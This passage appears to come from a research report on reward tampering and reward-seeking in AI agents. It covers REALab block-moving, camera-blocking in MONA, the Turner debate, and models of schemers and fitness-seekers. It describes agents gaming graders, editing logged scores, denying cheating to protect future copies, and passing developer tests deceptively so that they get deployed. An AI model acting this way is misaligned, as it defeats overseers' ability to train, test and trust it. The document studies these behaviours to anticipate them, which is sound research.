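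### What tampering reveals about the policy

On its training tasks, the standard agent fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it passed up apples for a higher reading. This isn't evidence that it had beliefs about the register or about reward, since ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain the behavior. Early in training the agent bumped into a block, the reading jumped, and the update made the agent more likely to repeat what it had just done. After enough repetitions, the agent went to the blocks whenever it saw them.

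The standard agent has something like an estimate of reward, since Q-learning trains a network to output the expected return of each possible action. But a network can assign a high number to "pick up the block" without representing why the block matters. The plain approval agent that used policy gradients did not choose its actions by such estimates, but it tampered at three times the accidental rate.

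Researchers could look for beliefs about reward by freezing the agent's weights and disconnecting the blocks from the register. An agent with only a habit would keep carrying blocks. If the agent instead saw that the reading no longer rose and went back to the apples, it would be a better candidate for an agent that represents reward, although it might just have learned in training to respond to the reading.

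### Tampering only within reach

The agents learned to tamper only where they came across the registers while exploring. An agent could solve the REALab tasks without noticing the registers at all, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, it did not explore enough to find out that moving them paid. Kumar and colleagues say they had to tune the difficulty by moving the registers closer or further away. The 78% is therefore partly a product of where the designers put the blocks, and it can't serve as an estimate of how often trained agents tamper in general. (Turner's essay relies heavily on this kind of limit on exploration.)

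Too little exploration can also keep an agent from learning *not* to tamper. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval came to favor the desired action in 95 of the 100 runs of the two-action problem. In the other five, the agent started with such a strong preference for tampering that it hardly ever tried the desired action.

Distance may protect less outside the simulator. Kumar and colleagues observe that an assistant has to interact with the person who rates it, so it will influence that person in its ordinary work. A news recommender, for example, will sometimes suggest polarizing articles while it is still learning. Also, if a single action is an instruction that another system carries out in a thousand steps, one unusual choice may be enough to tamper. Distance protects even less against the agent that Cohen describes, which could work out the trick with the paper before ever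 trying it.

### A later experiment with a camera

These early results come from small agents, and later work includes tampering by language models. *MONA* (2025) describes a more recent experiment of the same kind as REALab. It proposes a training method close to plain approval. The agent maximizes only its immediate feedback, and the foresight comes from an overseer's approval. One of the test environments is Camera Dropbox, usually a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push in all of them.

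The observed reward is +1 for every box in the hole, but the designers want only one box there and score each further box at −1. With two boxes, honest behavior earns an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 1, while blocking the camera earns an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of 0. Each step subtracts 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra moves always lose less than the second box adds. An agent is also far more likely to find this behavior by chance on a grid this small than in a large room with distant registers.

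Unlike moving a REALab block, blocking this camera leaves the reward calculation unchanged. The installed function does give 2 for two boxes, so delivered reward and training return are equally high. The agent has disabled the safeguard that would have ended the episode and used the extra time for specification gaming.

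## Sort out the dispute over "Reward is not the optimization target"

The standard agent in REALab passed up apples to move blocks that raised its reward, but it may have had no notion of reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes what trained agents do but probably won't become their main goal. Many people in the field replied. Some contradicted his claim, while others wrote about a different quantity or a different maximizer, so they and Turner could both be right.

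### Three claims

The essay numbers two claims. Turner later said that he should have listed a third, the definitional one, which he makes throughout.

| Claim | Quantity | Maximizer | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues | Delivered reward | The trained policy | Wanting reward, or choosing as if for it |
| Reward functions do not express goals | None: the claim is about what a reward function is | None | None |
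| Trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal | Delivered reward | The trained policy | Wanting reward terminally, as the main motive |

The definitional claim is about logic and the last one is a forecast, so a person can accept the definitional claim and reject the forecast. Olli Järviniemi did roughly that in the discussion below the essay. He ranked it among the best posts of the year, withdrew his review, then restored it with a clarification. He still didn't think it was a tautology that trained models optimize reward, but he thought various forms of reward-seeking behavior were very likely.

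In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the plain update described earlier and its refinement, PPO. He had already made an exception for AIXI, which he agrees would wirehead.

### Who says that agents maximize reward by definition

The essay's appendix quotes a well-known survey of reinforcement learning, which describes the agent's job as finding the policy that gets the most reinforcement over the long run. Turner takes this as a sign that the field confuses reward with the agent's goal. But "agent" here means the learner that searches for a policy, so the sentence correctly describes the algorithm.

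A better example comes from a commenter who disagreed with Turner. He wrote that reinforcement-learning agents must by definition optimize reward, and that they do so by changing their behavior over many trials. That is true of the algorithm, but it doesn't settle what a policy pursues once its weights have stopped changing.

Turner has also criticized a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and this criticism is right. Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and he infers "an inherent tendency" toward wireheading as the system becomes more intelligent. He assumes that the trained system seeks reward, without arguing that training produces such a system. This is partly excusable because, as another commenter recalled, many people in the 2010s expected advanced AI to plan explicitly for reward,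 the way the most celebrated game-playing programs of the time seemed to.

The charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, is weaker. Turner recalls Yudkowsky's 2022 *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* as assuming that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers more or less by definition. In one of the passages Turner objects to, Yudkowsky warns that a powerful AI strongly optimizing its reward signal will kill you, because the signal doesn't reliably show whether the AI did what you wanted. But he is describing what would go wrong if training did instill that goal, since he says the warning holds "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal". Elsewhere in the list he says that optimizing a system for something, even something exact and simple, "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction", which is very close to Turner's own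 definitional claim.

Another passage by Yudkowsky is closer to what Turner describes. In it, Yudkowsky writes that current methods, if they work at all, can in theory align an AI only to functions of its sense data and reward, and that an AI with such a goal would seize its reward button. Turner replies that nobody knows how to make a network care about its sense data or reward either. That is a fair objection to assuming that current methods, if they worked, would produce a reward-directed goal, but Yudkowsky still doesn't claim in this passage that trained agents want reward by definition.

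Turner also criticizes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The evidence is Turner's own account of a talk Bengio gave at an alignment workshop. According to Turner, Bengio argued that trained policies would by default maximize reward outside the situations they were trained in, and cited Cohen and colleagues on his next slide. When Turner objected, Bengio was incredulous but later seemed to back down. A commenter suggested that Bengio had only meant that training looks for a policy that maximizes reward, but Turner was fairly sure he had meant the policies themselves.

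Even if Turner remembers the talk correctly, Bengio was forecasting how policies generalize, and the paper he cited argues from stated assumptions. His forecast contradicts Turner's, but it would be a definitional error only if Bengio thought it needed no argument.

### Whether a reward function expresses a goal

Turner thinks that practitioners usually treat reward as a statement of how good a situation is, when its actual function is to reinforce behavior. For example, someone training a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but the treat is still a good one to give.

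He also asks what it would mean for a training objective to be "perfectly aligned" with writing good novels. It could mean that an agent can score well only by writing a good novel, that only good novels get the best score in some mathematical idealization, or that training on the objective in practice produces a model that writes good novels. Someone who designs a reward function by asking whether it "captures what we want" may have the first or second meaning in mind, but the third is the one that ultimately matters.

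This advice is useful, but it goes too far as a general claim. The policy-gradient update comes from trying to raise J, the average return, so the reward function does define an objective for the algorithm. The reward function also serves as the goal of an agent that plans with it, such as the rock-and-diamond agents. A reward that is harmless as reinforcement can be disastrous when a policy maximizes it. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, a bonus for reaching the halfway state steers a learner in the right direction early on, but the policy that maximizes it never reaches the prize. The closer training will get to the best policy under a reward function, the less a designer can ignore that policy.

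Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, asked Turner what the claim adds. One person says that a reward function is an objective that affects behavior only by reinforcing what the model already computes. Another agrees about the reinforcement but denies that the function is an objective. They seem to agree about everything that happens in the machine. Turner answered that the word "objective" leads people to reason badly. That may be true, but then this part of the dispute is about terminology.

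### What reward strengthens

Turner's argument for his forecast starts with a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If none of those thoughts was about reward, the person comes to like pizza and friends more, but not reward itself. But someone who had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would become more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading.

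He then imagines a supervisor who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and grabbing trash. Eventually the robot works out what the button does and sees that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to do so again. It has no apparent reason to want that, because training has never strengthened a thought about the button.

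A toy calculation shows how this works and where it can fail. Suppose two features influence whether a robot picks up an object. One is active when the object looks like trash, and the other when the robot expects a reward for picking it up. Each has a weight that starts at 0, and the robot picks up the object with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of the active features' weights. When the robot picks up the object and receives a reward G, the policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 1 adds G·(1 − p) to the weight of every active feature and leaves the other weights unchanged.

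- A robot that never expects a reward picks up some trash and earns 1. Its trash weight rises to 0.5 and its reward weight stays at 0, however long training lasts.
- A robot that does expect a reward picks up the same trash and earns 1. Both of its weights rise to 0.5.

The first robot is the one Turner describes. The second now cares equally about trash and reward, and nothing in this episode favors either.

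Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks later episodes will. He objects that when a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score better than trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favor that strategy over time. Suppose the supervisor makes two mistakes, and the second robot predicts both. It expects a reward for picking up something that doesn't look like trash, picks it up and earns 1, which raises its reward weight to 0.88. Then it sees real trash that the supervisor wants left alone, picks it up anyway and earns −1, which lowers its trash weight to 0.12. The two weights were tied before these mistakes, and now the robot strongly prefers reward.

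The toy model favors Christiano's argument because it gives the robot an accurate expectation of reward from the start. A real network would have to learn one, and might instead learn some other signal that correlates with reward. Turner asks why, if the robot works in a blue room, we shouldn't expect it to start acting for the sake of blue walls. The answer seems to be that blue walls go with reward in only one room, while an accurate prediction of reward is useful in every task. Turner partly concedes this in the essay. He says that if an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills only in its own context, whereas all of them might strengthen thoughts about reward. He adds that the same training selects equally for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

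Christiano also asked how updates that build on existing thoughts could produce new ones. GPT-3, for example, had no representation of what words mean early in its training, but it acquired one. Turner replied that a network learning to leave mazes has to distinguish exits from walls to choose its moves, so training will build features for exits and walls. The network doesn't have to represent the number in some register to do this. This is a good reply when the register doesn't help predict which moves are rewarded. It is less good for an assistant whose score depends on a particular rater's tastes, because the assistant has to learn about the rater to choose its answers, just as the network has to learn about exits and walls to choose its moves.

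Turner has retreated a little from his original claim about the mechanism, which was that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. In November 2022 he wrote that this isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and changed the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

### Whether the agent ever tries it

Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table of value estimates for every possible situation and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighboring situations. Suppose a drug worth 1,000 units of reward is 20 steps away, the discount factor is 0.9, and staying at home earns 1 per step. With discounting, staying is worth 10 in total and the drug is worth about 122, so the agent goes for the drug once the values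 have spread through the table.

The guarantee depends on covering every situation. A real-world agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so nobody will build one that explores like that, and Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit". In the discussion he imagined a glitch in the video game *StarCraft* that gives a million points for 300 precise actions in a row. A program with a 90% chance of getting each action right by accident would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts, and training can't strengthen behavior that never occurs, however large the reward.

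This is correct about tampering that is hard to stumble on, and it fits the REALab results, where agents learned to move the blocks only when the blocks were near their route. Turner also considers an AI that bumps into the reward button early in training, and says people should keep the button away from it until it understands what pressing the button would do. So he agrees that contact with the button trains button-pressing, and his forecast assumes that designers can prevent that contact. Designers can lock up a button, but it's harder to keep an assistant away from the people who rate it.

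Christiano thought exploration matters less than Turner supposed. Unless the reward function is almost perfect, the actions that earn the most reward in ordinary training will sometimes differ from those that best complete the task, even without a rare act of tampering. An agent can often score slightly better by considering what a rater will like, and it can learn this without discovering a glitch.

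Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner, took a position between the two. If reward and task completion go together in the first few examples, an agent might come to want to complete the task, get the reward, or both, and he thought it was hard to predict which. An agent that wanted to complete the task might later notice that some situations would train it to want reward instead, and avoid them, as a person might avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes would have softened Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try".

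### What selection for reward selects

Turner rejects the common argument that training selects agents for high reward and will therefore produce agents that aim at reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who aim at it. One counterexample is enough to show that the inference is invalid, but it doesn't show that AI training will go the same way. Turner has said elsewhere that people draw overly strong conclusions about AI from the comparison with evolution.

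He adds that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

The word "always" matters here. Suppose a grader misjudges 1% of 10,000 episodes. A policy that does the task and a policy that serves the grader can earn the same scores in the 9,900 episodes judged correctly, but the second can earn more in the other 100, so selection can favor it. Whether so small a difference determines what a network becomes also depends on which kind of policy is easier to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris's selection model is an attempt to make that question precise.

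### An agent with something to protect

Turner's remaining argument applies to agents that already have goals and understand how they learn. A robot that wants trash put away can foresee that pressing the reward button would make it want to press buttons, and that less trash would then get put away, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning holds for most goals and explains why people who love their dogs don't usually wirehead.

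In an exchange with Christiano, he described an agent that learned in training to like raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each. A new maze contains a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If the agent can predict that eating the blueberry will change its tastes, it can refuse to enter the maze, and then no update toward blueberries occurs.

One commenter found this agent implausible because it can predict its own updates but doesn't use that foresight to get more reward. He said a planning program like EfficientZero would go for the blueberry. He is probably right about EfficientZero, which its designers built to pursue predicted reward. But his example doesn't show what an agent would do if it already judged outcomes by the number of raspberries.

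Another commenter pointed out that *Risks from Learned Optimization* seems to predict the opposite behavior from the same motive. There, an agent that likes raspberries would take the blueberry, because a high score protects it from modification. Byrnes suggested that the two predictions assume different kinds of learning. If each experience immediately reshapes the agent's tastes, as a drug does, the agent should avoid the blueberry. If training instead scores whole policies at the end of an episode and keeps the high-scoring ones, the agent should eat the blueberry and go on liking raspberries.

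The argument therefore supports less than it seems to. An agent with other goals has a reason not to become a terminal reward-seeker, but in some kinds of training it has an equally good reason to become an instrumental one. It may even seize the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want to control the button just to stop anyone from changing its values. The essay quotes this in a footnote and correctly classes it as power-seeking, but power-seeking is also a concern.

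The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Christiano thinks that human brains contain much besides a search for reward, so the fact that people don't pursue reward is weak evidence about trained networks. In another footnote, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. This is very nearly the choice he uses to define a reward optimizer, though he doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal.

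### Planners, and a network that follows reward

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has been among Turner's harshest critics. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible continuations. Branwen argues that the search corrects the network's errors, so that with enough computation the program's choices converge on whatever earns the true reward. When such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to secure the win, because the reward depends only on winning, not on the margin.

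Turner replied that AlphaZero's search mostly relies on the network's own estimates, which might track something that coincided with reward in the past, such as winning. But Branwen's evidence is consistent with that, because in chess winning and earning reward are the same thing. AlphaZero maximizes training return. Its search covers only board positions, and no sequence of chess moves in its model leads to the computer memory where the score is stored, so it could maximize training return almost perfectly without ever tampering with the score.

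Branwen's other example applies to the methods that Turner's essay covers. The earlier button-presser had no inputs, so it kept pressing the left button after the reward moved to the right. Suppose researchers use the same model-free method to train a network that has a memory and takes its past rewards as input. During training, the reward often switches sides. Then they freeze the weights and switch the reward again. The network presses the unrewarded button a few times, perhaps five, then changes to the rewarded one without further training. Branwen concludes that a training method that does no planning can produce a policy that has reward as its target.

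The example shows that reward can guide a policy whose weights no longer change. If someone fed the network false rewards, it would presumably follow them. This is enough to say that it chooses as if for reward. But Branwen notes that a single line of code could replace the network, by counting recent rewards and deciding whether to stay or switch. Nobody would say that the line of code wants anything, so this behavior isn't enough to show that the network wants reward.

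### Cohen's answer

In the Hear This Idea interview, the hosts asked Michael Cohen, who argues in a paper that advanced agents will tamper with their reward, about Turner's essay. Cohen suggested avoiding the word "reward" and talking instead about any observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal. He also asked, of an agent that collects far more reward than any person could, "is that really going to happen without trying?"

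Cohen applied this to a common example of a network learning the wrong goal. A video-game character trains on levels where a star is always on the right, then meets a level with the star on the left. One kind of agent keeps going right because it is sure that was the aim. Cohen expects a more capable agent to try whichever explanation of the reward seems more likely, see whether a reward arrives and adjust. On this view, agents that learn a fixed substitute for reward are less capable, and more capable ones will replace them as AI advances.

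That is plausible for agents that see their reward while they act. Cohen grants that an agent can't run the test once it stops seeing its reward, though he thinks such agents will be of limited use in some settings. A deployed language model with fixed weights usually no longer sees its reward. It can still look for other evidence about what people want, such as the user's reactions, but then it is pursuing something other than delivered reward.

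His reply about evolution is more damaging to Turner's argument. Evolution can test a disposition only in real creatures, and sperm banks are too recent for people to have adapted to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks, or reward buttons, and train the policy on the simulated cases. The agent would then learn that tampering yields reward without ever having tampered, so limits on real exploration would no longer prevent it from learning this. This requires a training method that uses a world model, which plain policy-gradient methods do not.

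### Which replies contradict Turner

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that Turner had stated his case far too strongly and that fewer people had made the mistake than he supposed. Ngo had written earlier that an objective function matters because samples from it shape an agent's motivations, not because it defines them. Evan Hubinger said that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he co-wrote, had stated explicitly that nobody knew how to get an agent to optimize a specified reward function. Turner answered that people kept telling him the point was obvious and then reasoning as if they had never heard it. After later rereading an earlier essay on the difference between utility and reward, he conceded that at least some people had understood the point.

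| Reply | What it concerns | Bearing on Turner's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: predicting reward scores better than doing the task | Delivered reward, trained policy | Contradicts the forecast |
| Byrnes: the agent may want the task, the reward or both | Delivered reward, trained policy | Weakens the forecast to a possibility |
| Branwen: AlphaZero searches for what earns reward | Training return, a planner | Another quantity, and a method outside the essay's scope |
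| Branwen: a network with memory follows reward | Observed reward, trained policy | Contradicts "policies never target reward", which is broader than Turner's forecast |
| Cohen: capable agents test what earns reward | Observed reward, an agent that learns its goal as it acts | Contradicts the forecast for such agents |
| Ngo and Hubinger: few people held the view | What other researchers believed | Contradicts none of the three |

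None of these replies challenges the definitional claim, and several of the critics explicitly accept it. The remaining disagreement is about the forecast, specifically how often reward diverges from the task in training and whether the policy can predict where it will.

### What Turner changed in 2025

Turner returned to the subject on December 19, 2025, because people kept asking him whether language models that cheat on their tests had refuted him. He had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions were wrong before he decided that a model that hard-codes the expected answers is gaming the specification, whereas his essay was about agents that value the reward signal itself. In this report's terms, the cheating shows a high training return, not that the model wants delivered reward, which was the subject of his forecast.

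He stands by all three claims. For the forecast, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model very rarely altered its own reward function. He also warns against reading too much into a model's written reasoning. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might loosely mean "to do well", might be imitating what it has read about AI, or might want reward as a means to something else. The sentence counts against him only if the model wants reward for its own sake, and he thought nobody yet knew how to tell these cases apart reliably. In 2026, Højmark and colleagues published tests meant to find out at least whether beliefs about the grader guide what a model does.

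Turner now withdraws one of his old arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in training, and that agents wouldn't know about reward that early, just as people come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. It is like the robot in the toy calculation whose reward feature is active from the first episode. Turner says that in 2022 he was thinking mainly of robots that learn from scratch, and he did note in the original essay that he had not yet analyzed pretrained language models.

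This is a bigger concession than his summary of it suggests. His main reason for thinking that reward-seeking would not get started was the argument from what reward strengthens, and that argument no longer supports his conclusion for language models. The remaining argument is that other goals might fit the training data equally well.

He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of models' early knowledge of reward. He also thinks models may have learned a stereotype of clever AIs as reward-hungry, and may act it out once they think of themselves as clever AIs. Finally, he thinks giving a model a chosen priority has turned out to be easier than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one, perhaps just by telling the model to maximize its score.

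He still predicts that it won't happen spontaneously, and offers two tests. He would lose the first if a credible published result described a system trained by reinforcement learning that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
- It came to do so through standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximize reward.
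- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward, and doesn't merely find an unintended way to do the task.

He would lose the second if there were also good evidence that the behavior didn't come from stories about AI. For instance, researchers might reproduce it in a model that had never read such stories, or find that it persisted after they removed the stereotype from a model.

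As of early December 2026, there was no sign that either prediction had resolved against him. The conditions are narrower than his original definition of a reward optimizer, which doesn't mention influencing the signal. The boat that circled its targets met that definition, but it would fail the third condition. It's also unclear how to count a model that searches for strange answers that a learned reward model scores absurdly high. Turner lists such a search as reward optimization, but it leaves the scoring process intact.

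An older result comes surprisingly close to settling both predictions. The standard agents in REALab tampered at rates near or above 70% after ordinary training, without having read anything about AI. The result falls short mainly because settling the predictions requires diverse tasks, and each agent learned in a single small world.

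## Check arguments that training selects for reward-seeking

Turner replied to the simplest selection argument that choosing agents for their high reward doesn't make them aim at reward. Most people who now argue that training selects for reward-seeking accept this. They start from a model that understands how its training works, list the goals it might have, and work out which goal would lead to the highest score from an imperfect grader.

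### Two early statements of the threat

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on the blog Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical company that trains a very capable model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people at computers. It then goes through reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with people supplying much of the reward. Cotra expects Alex to understand its graders at least as well as an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay marks.

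The argument depends on the graders' mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by denying that the Earth goes round the Sun than by admitting it. Cotra concludes that training would push Alex to "play the training game", which means making its behavior look as good as possible and disregarding its trainers' intentions whenever they conflict with reward. Better graders would change which behavior earns the most reward. But honesty can at best earn as much as playing the training game, and only if Alex never sees a chance during training to score higher by being dishonest.

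Cotra defines "reward" as the discounted sum of future rewards up to the end of the current episode, which is the return from the present moment. The takeover part of the essay, where Alex seizes permanent control of its rewards so that it can always receive the maximum, seems to need a longer span. An agent that cares only about the current episode has little use for permanent control unless the episode is very long.

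The quantity also varies. Alex might care about the number that a data center finally records, about certain people entering a high number, or about those people believing that Alex does good work. The recorded number is stored reward, whereas people's beliefs needn't involve a number. Cotra argues that a sufficiently powerful Alex could serve any of these goals by taking control, so the differences matter little for the essay's purposes. They matter a good deal in a weaker system, which might be able to edit a number but not to fool anyone.

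Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) narrows the range of meanings and criticizes Cotra's essay for leaving it unclear. A "training-gamer" in Carlsmith's sense understands its training and deliberately aims at some component of the reward process, such as the sensor data, the evaluation, the number in memory or the update itself. These components nearly always agree during training, so Carlsmith groups them as "reward on the episode", but warns that models aiming at different components might behave very differently once the components diverge. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants this reward for its own sake, and a *schemer* pursues it to gain power later. If trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins and it comes to simply want the coins, Carlsmith would not count it as a training-gamer.

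Carlsmith also defines the episode by what training does, as the stretch of time over which training actively pressures a model to care about consequences. Training therefore doesn't penalize a model for ignoring everything that happens afterwards. Engineers may use "episode" for a different unit. Carlsmith cites a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues in which a supposedly short-sighted kind of Q-learning led very simple agents to optimize across episodes. Someone has to trace how the updates work to find out how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking.

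### From an action to influence on the deployed model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) present the argument as a causal diagram in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Their unit of analysis is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the model that affects its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would have acted differently without it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome.

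Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. In words, the main path through the diagram is

pattern → program → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → stronger pattern → influence on the deployed model → long-term effects

Each arrow means "causes". The step from reward to a stronger pattern is the policy-gradient update, which strengthens whatever computations favored the rewarded actions. A pattern is *fit* to the extent that the actions it favors increase its own influence on the deployed model.

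Suppose there are ten tests, one of which expects a wrong answer, and the reward model gives up to 5 points for style and presentation.

- An agent that wants correct programs passes nine tests and gets 3 points for presentation, for a reward of 12.
- An agent that wants to pass tests also satisfies the faulty one, for a reward of 13.
- An agent that wants reward satisfies the faulty test and writes whatever the reward model likes, for a reward of 15.

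Goals close to reinforcement do well for this reason. An agent that aims to pass tests neglects the other cause of reward, while an agent that aims at reward itself attends to every cause it knows about. The developers' intended motivation comes last here. It would tie for first only if the faulty test were fixed and the reward model's scores matched the developers' preferences.

However, reward-seeking is only one of the motivations that score 15. A schemer that wants power years from now also scores 15 if it thinks it must do well in training to get that power. So does an agent with two separate drives, one to pass every test and one to write in the style that the reward model prefers, even if it has no concept of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a collection of drives a *kludge*. All three have the same fitness in the diagram, so fitness alone can't show which one training would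 select.

### Wanting a high number in the log

An agent's goal can also be on a side branch of the diagram. For example, the software copies each score into a log, and normally no arrow leads from the log back to the update. An agent that wants the logged number to be high but can't access the log will still do well in training, because it can raise the number only by raising the score. Training then strengthens this desire just as it would a desire for delivered reward.

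If the same agent had access to the log, it might leave its program unfinished and change the entry to 100. As in the earlier example, the update still uses the program's low score, so a trainer that compares attempts makes the edit less likely.

If the trainer instead reads its scores from the log after the edit, the diagram gains an arrow from the log to the update. When the other attempts average 0.9, the trainer multiplies by 100 − 0.9 = +99.1, which strongly reinforces the edit. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that the fitness of such a goal depends on what the agent can do. So training on machines where the agent can't access the log can't remove a desire to edit it, and a deployed copy with wider access might act on that desire.

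### Episode, action or influence

Reward is not the only goal close to reinforcement. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen uses the name *fitness-seeker* for any agent that wants, for its own sake, either influence on the deployed model or something just before it in the chain of causes. He describes three kinds:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode.
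- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants a high return for the action it is taking now, and doesn't care how the other actions in the episode score.
- A *deployment-influence seeker* wants to be the pattern that drives the deployed model's behavior, even at the cost of reward.

The return on the action at step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

with r and γ as before. Under the usual arrangement for language models, with one reward at the end and no discount, a coding agent that writes, runs and repairs a program for a reward of 1 has a return of 1 on all three actions, the same as the reward for the episode. An agent that wants either quantity will do the same things, and training cannot favor one goal over the other.

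The goals differ if a rater scores each action separately and the trainer gives an action no credit for what happens later (γ = 0). Suppose the agent writes a function in its first action and extends it in its second. An untidy shortcut makes the first action look quick, which raises its score by 2 points, but the shortcut lowers the second action's score by 5.

| First action | Its rating | Rating of the second action | Total |
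|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy function | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 7 | 0 | 7 |

An agent that wants the highest total for the episode writes the tidy function. An agent that wants the highest rating for its current action takes the shortcut, which is rated 7 rather than 5. The update for the first action uses only that action's rating, so training also favors the shortcut, and caring about the whole episode is a disadvantage.

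If the first action again gets credit for later rewards, the shortcut changes its return by 2 − 5γ, which is positive only if γ is below 0.4. With γ = 1, the shortcut lowers the return by 3, and both agents write the tidy function. A far-sighted rater could get the same result by taking 5 points off the shortcut's reward in advance, leaving 2. MONA, the training method in the box-pushing experiment with the camera, relies on this kind of foresight. Mallen thinks MONA favors return-on-the-action seekers over reward-on-the-episode seekers but may produce something else, such as a kludge. He also finds return-on-the-action seeking less plausible when each action is a single token, because the model has so little computation to pursue that goal.

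Influence can also diverge from return. The policy-gradient method PPO limits how much one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Suppose a return of 10 is enough to reach that limit. A safe action always returns 10, while a gamble returns 200 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected return of 20, so an agent that wants return takes it. But the safe action gets the full increase in probability every time, and the gamble gets it only one time in ten, so an agent that wants influence takes the safe action. An agent that valued return only up to some ceiling would also take the safe action, and Mallen considers such an agent just as plausible.

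Developers also select models by testing them before deciding which to deploy. They might truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, when the model knows that they will retrain it if it accepts. The reward-on-the-episode seeker accepts, and the developers train the tendency away or don't deploy the model. The deployment-influence seeker and a competent schemer decline and remain candidates for deployment. Once the diagram includes these choices, a pure reward-seeker is no longer among the fittest agents. Anyone who predicts reward-seeking from selection therefore has to specify what selects the model, since the reward used in training may be only part of it.

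### One episode, or every copy of the model

In 2026 the discussion turned to whether a reward-seeker would care only about reward in its current episode or about the reward of every copy that shares its weights. Carlsmith had already excluded a model that wants to "maximize my reward over all time" from the reward-on-the-episode seekers. Carlsmith counts such a model as a schemer if it performs well now in order to gain power over future rewards.

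Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode need not match a single transcript. If a coding agent finishes a task and trainers then ask it to confess any cheating, with a separate reward for an honest confession, the transcript contains two episodes. If several transcripts contribute to one project and receive a joint score, they form a single episode.

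Maximizing reward in the current episode can conflict with maximizing reward across all copies of the agent. Suppose an agent cheated on a task and is asked about it. It gets a reward of 1 for confessing and 0 for denying it, but it expects a confession to help the developers close the loophole, which would reduce later copies' total reward by 20. An agent that cares only about its current episode confesses, while one that cares about all copies denies the cheating. The denial gets the lower reward, so training pushes against the goal of maximizing reward across copies.

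An agent with the broader goal can escape that pressure by confessing anyway, to protect a goal it expects to serve better later. It would then be indistinguishable in training from an agent with the narrower goal. This takes more skill than wanting only the episode's reward, because the agent has to recognize the pressure, plan around it and forgo gains it could easily get for other copies. The change from the broader goal to the narrower one may also be small, since both are about reward and differ only in what the agent counts as itself.

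If episodes never affect one another, no such choice arises and both goals earn the same reward. An agent might then keep whichever sense of self it brought to reinforcement learning. That could well be the broad one, because people usually write about an AI model as a single character with one name, and developers may train it to see itself that way. Carlsmith argues more generally that goals may not come with time limits by default. Training penalizes a longer-range goal only when acting on it reduces reward in the episode. On balance, interaction between episodes favors the narrow goal, at least while models aren't very good at protecting their goals.

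### What reward could mean when nobody is scoring

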